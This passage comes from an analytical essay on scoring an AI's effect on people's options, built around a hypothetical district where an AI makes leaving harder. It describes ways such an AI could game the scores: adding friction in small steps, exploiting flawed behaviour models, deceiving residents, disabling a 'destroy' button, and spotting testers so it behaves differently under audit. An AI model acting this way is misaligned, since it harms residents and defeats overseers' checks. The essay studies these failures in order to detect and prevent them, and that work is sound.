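Both sides of the condition use pol(P), the policy people would really follow, so friction and ignorance count against the AI whenever they change what people with a given goal would do or achieve. If a resident who wanted to leave would give up at step 140, V reflects that failure. The condition applies to each goal separately, so a better bus service that helps with one goal can't make up for a closed road that hinders another.

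The condition is only as strict as its baseline, which is life with the AI switched off. Suppose a resident who wanted to leave had a 0.60 chance of succeeding before the AI took over, and has a 0.98 chance in January. The AI could then add 48 steps to the original two, lowering her chance to 0.605, and still meet the condition. The meaning of "off" is also unclear, because people without this AI might switch on another one like it. A designer can avoid this problem by setting the baseline at what people could achieve on their own within a limited time, such as a month.

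Somebody also has to decide which goals belong in S. If S contained every conceivable goal, the AI could take hardly any useful action, since even a new clinic frustrates anyone who wanted the site to stay a meadow. If S contained a kidnapper's goals, the AI could not protect his victims. Non-obstruction is also a pass/fail test, not a score, and an AI that does nothing passes.

### Capability across possible goals

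Heitzig and Potham grade success as Cote does, but they ask how someone would behave if she had a given goal, and they do this for a wide range of goals. A goal, for them, is a set of states in which the person would have what she wanted, such as all the states in which she lives by the sea. Her capability C for a goal is 1 once she has attained it and 0 if the model ends without it. At any earlier point,

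C(now) = γ × expected C(next step)

where γ is a discount factor below 1. If she is two steps from her goal, each step has a 99 per cent chance of working and γ is 0.99, her capability is 0.99² × 0.99², or about 0.96. Capability is therefore the chance of success, marked down for the wait. The calculation assumes that she acts as the behaviour model predicts for someone with that goal, that the AI follows its own policy, and that other people's behaviour is an average over the goals they might have.

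Six axioms narrow down the form of C without fixing it completely. Heitzig and Potham say openly that they then chose the simplest formula that fits. The axioms for combining the capabilities into one number, which they call individual power, do more of the work. In plain words:

- Neutrality: only the levels of capability matter, not which goals they belong to.
- Monotonicity: power rises smoothly with each capability.
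- Independence: a goal for which she is equally capable in two situations has no effect on how the situations compare.
- Unreachable goals: adding a goal she has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
- Reliability preference: moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Delay invariance: slowing everything down equally never reverses a comparison.
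- Additivity: if her life splits into two unrelated parts, her power is the sum of her power in each.

The first four imply that the score adds up some function f of each capability and then transforms the total. The reliability preference makes f curve upwards. Delay multiplies every capability by the same factor, and the only suitable functions whose comparisons survive this are powers, so f(C) must be proportional to C^ζ with ζ above 1. For the last step, consider a pair of unrelated goals, one from each part of her life. Her capability for attaining both is the product of her capabilities for each, so the totals for the two parts multiply. A logarithm turns that product into a sum, which gives

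I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

If she can attain any one of k goals for certain, her power is log₂ k bits, the same as empowerment would give.

Heitzig and Potham prefer to set ζ at 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. Suppose a person faces k possible outcomes. If she can bring about whichever she likes, her power is log₂ k. If a lottery picks one at random whatever she does, her capability for each outcome is 1/k and her power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. When ζ is 2, this equals −log₂ k, so having no control scores as far below zero as full control scores above it. The argument is neat, but there is little other reason to prefer 2 to 1.8.

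### How knowledge and ability enter

Capability differs from what the best possible plan would achieve only because of the behaviour model. Heitzig and Potham sketch a simple model in which a person acts out of habit some of the time and otherwise picks better-looking actions more often than worse ones. The parameter β describes how sharply she tells them apart. Her expectations about other people, including social norms, affect which actions look better to her. Since β can vary with the situation, the AI scores higher if it lets people choose when they are rested and unhurried than if it makes them choose when they are exhausted.

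*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* presents an earlier version of the theory, which uses two estimates of a person's chances. Her own estimate determines what she does, and the AI's estimate is used to predict how well it will turn out. The theory assumes that she expects the worst from the AI unless a binding commitment rules it out. Suppose the guard at the gate would honour her permit but isn't obliged to. She expects him to refuse, so she never applies, and her capability for living by the sea is close to zero. If the AI commits itself to honouring permits, she applies and her capability rises sharply. Heitzig and Potham assume this pessimism because it gives the AI a reason to publish its rules without having to guess what anyone wants, not because they think people are really like that.

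The 2026 paper is purely theoretical, and leaves the estimation of power in realistic settings, along with any empirical validation, to a companion paper.

### Five options, graded

The table treats each of the resident's five options as a separate goal, with ζ set to 2. The grades are invented, except the 0.13 calculated earlier for leaving in December.

| Situation | Count | Sum of grades | Power in bits |
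|---|---|---|---|
| All five certain | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| One certain, four at 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Two certain, no others | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| All five certain, after 20 extra steps | 5 | 5 | 1.74 |
| Leaving at 0.13, four certain | 5 | 4.13 | 2.01 |
| Leaving removed, four certain | 4 | 4 | 2.00 |

When four of the five options drop to 0.5, the count stays at 5 and the sum falls to 3. Power falls further, because each doubtful option contributes only 0.5² = 0.25. The total is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so she has as much power as someone with only two options, both certain.

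In the fourth row, every option is as certain as before but takes 20 steps longer, and γ is 0.99. Cote's sum doesn't change, since her chance of success is the same. Power falls by 0.58 bits, which is 2 × 20 × log₂(1/0.99). Delay invariance makes this loss the same whatever her initial capabilities, so an AI doesn't get a smaller penalty for delaying people who already have little power.

The last two rows describe the district in December, ignoring the discount for delay. The 198 extra steps lower the sum of grades by most of the amount that removing the option would. They lower Heitzig and Potham's measure by nearly as much as removal would, because 0.13 squared is less than 0.02. An AI scored in this way would lose about as much of its score for making it almost impossible to leave as for locking the gate.

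### Menus and confirmations

Heitzig and Potham also work out how an AI that pursues power would design a menu. Suppose it can offer any number of options, k, each leading to a different outcome, and the person sometimes picks the wrong one. If β determines how likely she is to pick the option she intends, power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β and ζ both at 2, the best menu has about six options.

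| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the intended one | Sum of grades | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 3.58 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 5.60 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 6.55 | −0.22 |

The sum of grades keeps rising as the menu grows, although it never exceeds about 7.4. An AI that maximised it would give the resident a list of 50 options and count this as an improvement, even though she would get what she wanted about one time in eight. This is a strong argument for some preference for reliability, but it rests on the rather crude assumption that extra entries always confuse people. People can use a telephone directory because it is in alphabetical order, and a better behaviour model would account for how options are organised.

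In the result on confirmation, a person wants the AI to do either A or B and gives the wrong instruction with probability ε each time. The AI can act at once or ask her to confirm first, and if she fails to confirm, they start again. With ε at 10 per cent and γ at 0.99, her capability for getting the one she wants is 0.89 if the AI obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so asking once is best. If it asked nine times, her capability would be 0.77, lower than if it had never asked. The score would therefore give the AI a reason to drop most of the "are you sure?" screens on the exit form, as long as the model allowed for people's mistakes on them. It would penalise extra screens even more if the model included people who give up at a screen instead of starting again.

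That calculation assumes the AI cares only about the person's current power. An AI that also cares about her later power has another reason to hesitate before carrying out an irreversible order. She can choose either way until it acts, so delay keeps her power higher for longer. Heitzig and Potham argue that the AI will obey eventually, since a goal it never helps her attain adds nothing to her power. But it could still delay a decision like moving house for a long time.

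### One secure option or several doubtful ones

Uzunov notes that grading makes new comparisons possible. One option that is sure to work can outweigh several that probably won't, since a grade of 1 is more than three grades of 0.3 added together. Heitzig and Potham's measure favours the secure option more heavily. When grades are simply added, two options with a 50% chance of working match one certain option, but it takes four under Heitzig and Potham's measure when ζ is 2. If each option has a 10% chance, it takes ten when grades are added and a hundred under their measure.

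One secure option can be more useful than several doubtful ones. If the resident knows she can leave in June, she can give notice on her flat and enrol her children in a new school. She can't do either on a one in ten chance, even if she has ten different options with those odds. A secure option also lets her turn down bad offers from the people who control the doubtful ones.

But reliability isn't worth that much in every case. A patient may care far more about a 10 per cent chance of a cure than about a guaranteed place in a pleasant hospice, and squaring cuts the cure's contribution to 0.01. Squaring also steers an AI's effort away from options that have become nearly useless, because it gains very little by starting to repair them. Raising an option from 0.10 to 0.15 adds 0.0125 to the total inside the logarithm, about a seventh of the 0.0925 added by raising one from 0.90 to 0.95.

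### When the total hides a loss

Uzunov gives an example in which adding up the chances seems to give the wrong result. Bob, from a rich family, has a 0.9 chance of going to Harvard and the same chance of going to Yale. Carol, from a poorer family, has a 0.15 chance at each, plus a 0.8 chance at each of two less attractive places. Carol's total is 1.9 and Bob's is 1.8, so she counts as freer. Her total would still be 1.9 if her chances at Harvard and Yale fell to 0.1 and the others rose to 0.85, or if all four became 0.475, which would more than triple her original chances at the two places she most wants.

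Heitzig and Potham's formula gives Bob 0.70 bits of power and Carol 0.41. This matches Uzunov's intuition, but only because Bob's chances are higher, since the formula doesn't distinguish between the universities. When Carol's chances at Harvard and Yale fall to 0.1 and her chances at the other two improve, her power rises to 0.55. When all four chances become 0.475, it drops to −0.15. Carol's power moves in the wrong direction both times.

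The same thing can happen in the district. Suppose leaving has a grade of 0.98 and the other four options have 0.8 each. The AI closes the road, which cuts the grade for leaving to 0, and spends the money it saves on the clinics, the schools and the appeals office, which raises the other four to 0.95. The sum of grades falls from 4.18 to 3.80, so a penalty based on the sum would detect some loss. But power rises from 1.82 bits to 1.85. This happens because of neutrality, which has the same effect here as anonymity has in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. Under neutrality, only the levels of capability matter, so leaving counts exactly as much as any other goal at the same level.

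Heitzig and Potham have a good reply. The sum runs over goals, and leaving is a means to many of them. If the resident can attain 1,000 goals for certain, and 300 of them require living somewhere else, closing the road lowers her score by 0.51 bits. Losing one minor goal, such as a blue identity card, lowers it by 0.0014 bits, less than a three-hundredth as much. Important options therefore get more weight without anyone having to label them important. How much weight they get depends on how finely someone divided the list of goals, as it does with the states in relative reachability.

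Even with a good list, removing an option that people would insist on keeping can raise the total. In Heitzig and Potham's model, an AI's help raises a person's power, and the AI controls two buttons, one to pause it and one to destroy it. Each working button gives the person one more bit of choice, and in the case the paper plots, the AI's help is worth 10 bits. If she might well press "destroy", the AI disables that button, which leaves her better off by the measure because pressing it would lose her the 10 bits for good. The AI leaves the pause button working provided she is unlikely to use it more than about one time in eleven. A district that wanted to be able to get rid of its AI might object to losing the destroy button, and Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such effects are undesirable.

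The score is far stricter about trade-offs between people than about those within one person's life. It combines each person's power, I, into P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum runs over everyone affected and ξ sets how much inequality matters. If ξ is 1 and two neighbours have 1 bit each, no amount of extra power for one can make up for reducing the other to 0. Among a single person's goals, however, the score rewards inequality, so the AI lowers it least by giving up a resident's weakest option.

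A designer could add a floor for particular options. The AI could then raise total power freely, as long as nobody's capability for leaving, or for switching the AI off, fell below its level on a fixed date. This applies non-obstruction's one-goal-at-a-time test to a short list of options, so it doesn't forbid every new clinic. But somebody now has to say which options matter most, and avoiding that was part of these scores' appeal.

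## Gaming a graded score, and testing options from outside

When an AI stretches the process of leaving from two steps to 200, a graded score falls only if the behaviour model predicts that residents will give up and the baseline is a time when leaving was easier. An AI that can no longer gain by keeping a useless option on the list can still gain from an error in the behaviour model or the baseline.

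### A model that expects too much of people

December's grade of 0.13 for leaving assumes a 99 per cent chance of getting through each step. If the behaviour model puts that chance at 99.9 per cent, the grade rises to 0.82. The model is wrong by less than one percentage point per step, so an inspector who checked it one form at a time might never notice. If she watched 100 people fill in a single form that one person in a hundred fails on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that all 100 would succeed, which would seem to confirm the optimistic figure. She would be much more likely to notice the error if she watched 100 people attempt the whole route, because about 13 would finish instead of the 82 the model predicts.

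A model that underestimates people is just as useful to the AI. If the model infers from December's records that residents give up easily, it may predict that only 5 per cent would complete even two steps. Adding 198 more steps would then lower the grade by at most 0.05, instead of 0.85.

Heitzig and Potham warn that the training of the world model, its level of detail and the choice of possible goals could all lead to errors of this kind by producing "convenient" but inaccurate models. They are particularly worried about "wishful thinking" about human behaviour. This is one reason their AI favours higher-scoring actions but doesn't always take the top one, which may rank first because of a mistake in the model. This makes the AI exploit such mistakes less often but doesn't remove them, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

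Whether an AI can benefit from an optimistic model depends on how it learns. If it plans with the same model that produces its score, it has little reason to add the 198 steps, because it expects most people who want to leave to get through them anyway. The danger is greater if the AI learns its task by trial and error, discovers that departures drop whenever the forms get longer, and gets its option score from a separate model that nobody has updated. Designers can look for disagreement between the two models. For example, an AI that runs transport has to forecast how many seats the buses out of the district will need. If that forecast drops by 80 per cent after a new form is introduced but the grade for leaving hardly changes, then either one of the models is wrong or many residents stopped wanting to leave at the same time.

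### What the AI owes people who plan badly

Critics have made a similar point against non-obstruction, the rule that switching the AI on must not leave people worse off for any goal in a chosen set. If the behaviour model assumes that people plan well, the rule doesn't protect them when they plan badly. The AI could arrange things so that anyone who makes every choice correctly does better than before, while anyone who makes a mistake does terribly. In the district, it might replace the two steps with a one-day procedure for residents who file six papers in the right order, and take away the flat of anyone who gets the order wrong. The AI would still have kept the rule, because a perfect planner could leave faster than before.

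Predicting people's mistakes accurately creates a different problem, because the rule then protects whatever those mistakes would have produced. Suppose residents who move away can't yet tell whether they will care more about the sea or about a good hospital, and would all choose the same coastal town. That town is ideal for someone who cares about the sea, but only 40 per cent as good as the best option for someone who cares about the hospital. The AI knows of a second town that is 99 per cent as good for the first kind of person and much better for the second. Most people would want to hear about it. But if the AI tells them, those who turn out to care only about the sea will probably choose the second town and get 99 per cent instead of 100. The rule therefore gives the AI a reason to withhold the information.

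One possible fix is to compare the AI's effect with what people would achieve if they knew everything the AI knows. This removes the reward for secrecy, but it again assumes planners who are better than real people, which leaves the AI free to let real people fail.

The researcher who proposed the rule replies that it is a conceptual frame for explaining why we would want an AI that lets people correct it, not a procedure for choosing an AI's actions. He likens it to Kepler's laws, which are not a method for getting to the moon. He accepts that the comparison the rule requires would be extremely hard to compute. He also says that if people were bad at pursuing most goals, even an AI they could correct at any time wouldn't lead to good outcomes. He thinks they are reasonably good at it, so an AI could help people with opposite goals by, for example, giving them a lot of money and shutting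 itself off. His critic answers that people can also waste money, for instance on software with a hidden bug that works against them.

They did agree on one change, which was to allow a small margin. For every goal, the AI would have to leave people with at least 98 per cent of what they could have achieved without it. It could then mention the second town, because 99 per cent is above that minimum.

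The comparison with Kepler's laws is fair, but it doesn't help the district's designers, who need a rule for choosing actions. They would have to get the behaviour model right first, and a 2 per cent margin is of little use when the model's estimate is 0.69 too high.

### Two per cent at a time

A margin also needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose the AI may lower the resident's chance of leaving by up to 2 per cent at each review, and each review compares her chance with what it was at the previous review. If the AI uses the full allowance 50 times, she keeps 0.98⁵⁰ of her original chance, or 36 per cent.

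The changes in the district over the year would pass this test. Two extra steps, each with a 1 per cent risk of failure, cut her chance by 1.99 per cent, just inside the margin. With two reviews a week, the AI could add two steps at each of 99 reviews and go from two steps in January to 200 in December without breaking the rule. The reductions would compound in the same way if 50 separate AIs each cut her chance by 2 per cent once.

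A penalty doesn't have this weakness if it counts every loss in full. The 99 small losses add up to 0.98 − 0.13 = 0.85, the same as one large loss. An AI can get around limits and pass/fail tests by adding friction slowly, but it can avoid a penalty this way only if each loss is too small to measure.

The baseline for a penalty can still cause other problems. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines. The first is the starting state, the world as it was when the AI began work. Using it would catch slow friction, but it also penalizes the AI for changes other people make. In the sushi gridworld, an AI with this baseline takes the dish off the conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. In the district, such an AI would have a reason to stop residents from having children or taking out mortgages, since both make it harder to leave.

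The second baseline is what would have happened if the AI had never acted. With this baseline, the AI has no reason to interfere with the customer, but it may undo its own work. In another gridworld, it earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. It then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the AI.

The third baseline, called stepwise, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It avoids both faults but misses delayed effects. If the AI puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the break isn't counted, because by then the situation used for comparison also has the vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both situations forward, as if the AI did nothing more, and compare them at every step. They note that Turner and colleagues compare the two at only one later moment. If that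 moment were 12 months away, an AI could issue health certificates that expire after 13 months, and the comparison would miss the expiry.

A fixed date can still work for a few important options, such as leaving, as long as the operators ignore changes residents have made to their own lives. A resident who takes out a mortgage makes it harder for herself to leave, but the AI shouldn't try to stop her from borrowing.

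### False beliefs and bystanders

An AI can sometimes raise people's chances by deceiving them about each other. Suppose a bus leaves the district only if 20 people book, and each person will book only if she expects the others to. If the AI falsely tells everyone that the bus is nearly full, they all book, the bus runs, and the lie comes true. But the AI could also tell residents that their neighbours will report anyone who jumps the queue at the departures desk. Nobody jumps it, so the queue moves faster, and nobody finds out that the neighbours would have done nothing.

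Heitzig and Potham expect an AI maximising their measure might do this where accurate beliefs would make people less able to reach their goals. They suggest a penalty on the gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI's behaviour model predicts, which would also give the AI a reason to share its model with them. The penalty should help in both cases. However, if the model's predictions are too optimistic, the penalty rewards the AI for making residents equally optimistic.

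A behaviour model can also determine what happens to people whom the score leaves out, such as the bystanders that Yang and colleagues studied. The assistants in their grids could move boxes into or out of people's way. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and compared the bystander's influence with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

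The most capable assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three turns. When the researchers trained it to infer the user's goal and help with it, the bystander lost influence in 96 per cent of layouts, compared with 27 per cent when they trained it to maximise the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the assistant modelled the bystander. The first assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and freezing the bystander removed that noise. The second assumed that the bystander would move at random. If they are right, this crude assumption happened to protect the bystander, because the assistant had already allowed for the disturbance when it calculated the user's prospects.

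In some layouts, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left it there. This counted as a loss only because the baseline was an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. It would not have counted as a loss if the baseline assistant had done nothing.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's. In 106 layouts where the bystander had lost influence, the combined objective increased it in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. The method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowded place.

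### Tests the AI does not run

An AI that reports on its own effects can make any of these errors without anyone noticing. People outside the system can check by measuring whether residents can use their options, but their tests are informative only if the AI behaves the same way during a test as it does otherwise. Laboratory emissions tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars were misleading because the cars' software detected the test conditions and fully controlled pollution only then. The company admitted this in 2015, after researchers measured the exhaust of cars on ordinary roads.

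A sludge audit is the easiest test to run. An auditor lists every form, fee, visit and waiting period between a person and an option, then adds up the time and money. One official could probably audit the process for leaving in a few weeks, and would find the rise from two steps to 200. The audit measures what the procedure demands, but not how many people can cope with it. An AI that expected an audit could keep the written procedure short and ask each applicant for "just one more document". Auditors should therefore check both the rulebook and the files of real applications, including abandoned ones.

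Timed attempts by testers would reveal those extra requests. The operators might pay 50 people to apply to leave, and record how far each one gets and how long it takes. If all 50 succeed, the true failure rate is probably below 6 per cent. At 20 hours each, one round of testing for a single option takes 1,000 hours. The testers also need to resemble the residents, because a healthy 25-year-old with a law degree will find most procedures easy.

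The AI might recognise the testers by their thin records (an account opened last week, no doctor, no children) and rush them through. It would have much more trouble identifying residents who already meant to apply and are paid to keep a diary. If the testers get out in two days and the diarists take four months, the AI has probably spotted the testers.

A comprehension check measures what people know. After residents have read a notice or talked to the AI, an outsider asks them whether they may leave, how they would apply and what they would lose. Each interview takes a few minutes, so most of the expense is reaching people who don't answer surveys, and they may well be the ones who know least. An AI that knew the survey date could send everyone a reminder the week before. If it knew the questions, it could drill residents in the facts the survey covers and stay vague about the rest. Outsiders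 can make this harder by changing the dates and the questions.

None of these tests shows why people who could apply don't. In *Combodied Agents*, a preprint about AI that supports people's health and habits, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that watching behaviour can't settle this, because what people do also reflects their motivation, health, past dealings with the system and unrecorded circumstances. Ding and colleagues recommend randomized interventions where possible.

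For the district, this could mean a randomized offer of help, as in the food-assistance trial in Pennsylvania. The operators would offer 1,000 randomly chosen residents a helper who fills in the forms and comes to the interview, and compare them with 1,000 others. If 90 people in the first group leave within a year and 20 in the second, about 70 in every thousand stayed because of an obstacle a helper could remove. The helpers must not persuade anyone to leave, or the trial will also count people who left because they were persuaded. The operators would have to pay the helpers, and the second group would go a year without help that might have let them leave.

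An AI could pass this test by making the two groups look alike. It could process the second group's applications quickly while the trial lasts, or obstruct the first group until a helper makes no difference. In both cases the trial would show no effect. The operators would need to look at how many people in each group left, and at the years before and after the trial.

### Where people drop out

A coverage cascade follows a group of people through the stages between needing something and getting it. Tanahashi proposed the best-known version for health services in 1978. According to *A continuous quality improvement strategy to strengthen screening practices*, which describes a plan to use his model in Nigeria, he argued that coverage should mean the percentage of people who receive good service, not the percentage a service reaches. *Unmet needs for hypertension diagnosis among older adults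 in Myanmar* lists his five stages: the people for whom a service is available, those who can use it, those who are willing to use it, those who use it, and those who receive effective care.

The table applies these stages to 1,000 residents who want to leave. The numbers are invented, except that 13 per cent of applicants succeed, as before.

| Stage | Residents remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
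| The district has staff and buses for departures | 1,000 | 0 |
| They can spare the time and money | 600 | 400 |
| They are willing to go through the procedure | 300 | 300 |
| They apply | 200 | 100 |
| They get out | 26 | 174 |

The AI could truthfully report that it had handled 200 applications. The cascade shows that only 26 people got out and that the largest loss came before anyone had filled in a form. But it has no separate stage for knowledge, so residents who have never heard that they may leave would be counted with everyone else who doesn't apply. The district would need to add a sixth stage to count them separately.

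Real cascades can be as steep. *Barriers to Accessing Eye Health Services in Suburban Communities in Nampula, Mozambique* reports that availability and access problems reduced potential coverage by 57 per cent, and that acceptability and contact problems brought the reduction to 66 per cent. The study did not assess whether treatment worked. Its participants lived on the outskirts of a city and were better off than most people in the province, so coverage elsewhere is probably lower.

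Measuring a cascade takes a lot of work because every stage needs its own data. For availability alone, the checklist in *Towards leaving no one behind in North Macedonia* covers the number of health facilities, outreach, the skills and distribution of staff, medicines, equipment, laboratories and ambulances. An AI could also pass by shifting the losses to a stage that nobody measures closely.

The number at the top, how many residents would like to leave the district, is the easiest to manipulate. A doctor can identify people with high blood pressure by measuring it, whether or not they want treatment, but no instrument identifies people who would like to leave. If the AI supplies the number, it can understate it, reporting that only 30 residents wanted to leave and that 26 of them did. Someone other than the AI would have to ask residents in confidence.

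### What take-up can show

Low take-up doesn't prove that an option is closed, since contented residents may use it as little as frightened or uninformed ones. Some options, such as a fire exit or the right to switch the AI off, are valuable even though people almost never use them. People may even use an option less because it works well. If patients can leave a clinic easily, the clinic has a reason to treat them better, so fewer want to leave.

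High take-up would be a bad target for the same reasons. An AI that had to make 10 per cent of residents leave each year could close the schools, nag people into going, or pay them to move out for a week and come back. A score based on take-up would credit the AI for these departures, though the residents had gained no new choice.

A change in take-up is better evidence than the level of take-up. Deshpande and Li could attribute a fall in applications to office closings because they could compare the affected areas with similar ones. Without such a comparison, higher rents outside the district could just as easily explain a fall in departures.

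Take-up is also more informative when people have already said what they want. An independent body could ask a sample of residents every January what they hope to do that year, then ask them in December what happened. Suppose that 100 of them planned to leave, and that 15 left, 60 tried and failed, and 25 changed their minds. The 60 failed attempts are strong evidence of an obstacle, but the 25 changes of mind are harder to interpret because the AI may have influenced them. If residents suspected that the AI could see their answers, fewer would admit to wanting to leave.

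### Simulated residents

Designers will be tempted to use language models to play residents, because human testers are slow and expensive. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how well such simulations match people. They had 451 people play the customer in a standard test of customer-service agents, a part normally played by a language model. They then compared these conversations with ones in which 31 simulators played the customer. The 165 tasks were airline and retail requests, such as booking a flight or returning an order.

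The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people pushed back. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with real customers. Simulators also rated the service too highly, and more capable models did not reliably make more realistic customers.

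This kind of patience matters far more over 200 steps than over a short conversation. If a simulated resident fails at one step in a thousand, she has an 82 per cent chance of getting out, the same as under the optimistic behaviour model.

The evidence shows a smaller gap between simulators and people in success rates than in style. Zhou and colleagues combine six measures of realism into an index, on which the best simulator scored 76 out of 100 and people compared with other people scored 92.7. Much of the shortfall is in style, such as politeness and length, which hardly matters for an option score. In success rates, the closest of the leading simulators differed from people by about 0.10 on average, and separate groups of people differed from one another by 0.08. But these people were paid to play a customer and were probably more patient than a resident filling in her fourth form after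 work, so the true gap may be wider.

The choice of simulator also affects the score. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the same agent and changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two versions of Claude Sonnet. An AI that could choose the model that simulates its residents could raise its score by that much without improving anything.

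Simulated residents are still useful for finding closed options. If a simulated resident that never tires can't get out of the district, most real residents won't either. If it does get out, someone still has to test the route with real people.

### Grading conversations

Two other projects examine how AI assistants affect people in conversation. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests assistants on six behaviours that support or undermine human agency. Language models write the users' questions and grade the replies, so the test is easy to repeat but has the weaknesses of simulated users. It found low to moderate support for agency overall. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation, so the overall figure doesn't show the fault that might worry a resident most. The benchmark grades only replies, so an assistant could score well even if the office it works for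 loses every application.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million real conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A Claude model rated each conversation's potential to cause any of these on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, although that is not a demanding standard on such a short scale.

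Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the two other kinds were rarer. Rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for her. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actions in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, since someone who follows a chatbot's advice may not regret it until later, and then has little reason to go back and tell it.

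In a separate set of rated conversations, users approved of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than average. If the same is true in the district, an AI scored on residents' approval could learn to take over their decisions. Sharma and colleagues add that people may sometimes truly want to defer to an AI, so the ratings don't prove that users were mistaken.

The definition deliberately leaves out how many options a person has. Sharma and colleagues say that a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. By this measure, an AI that closed the road out of the district would do no harm if it told residents the truth about the closure and helped them decide for themselves how to live with it.
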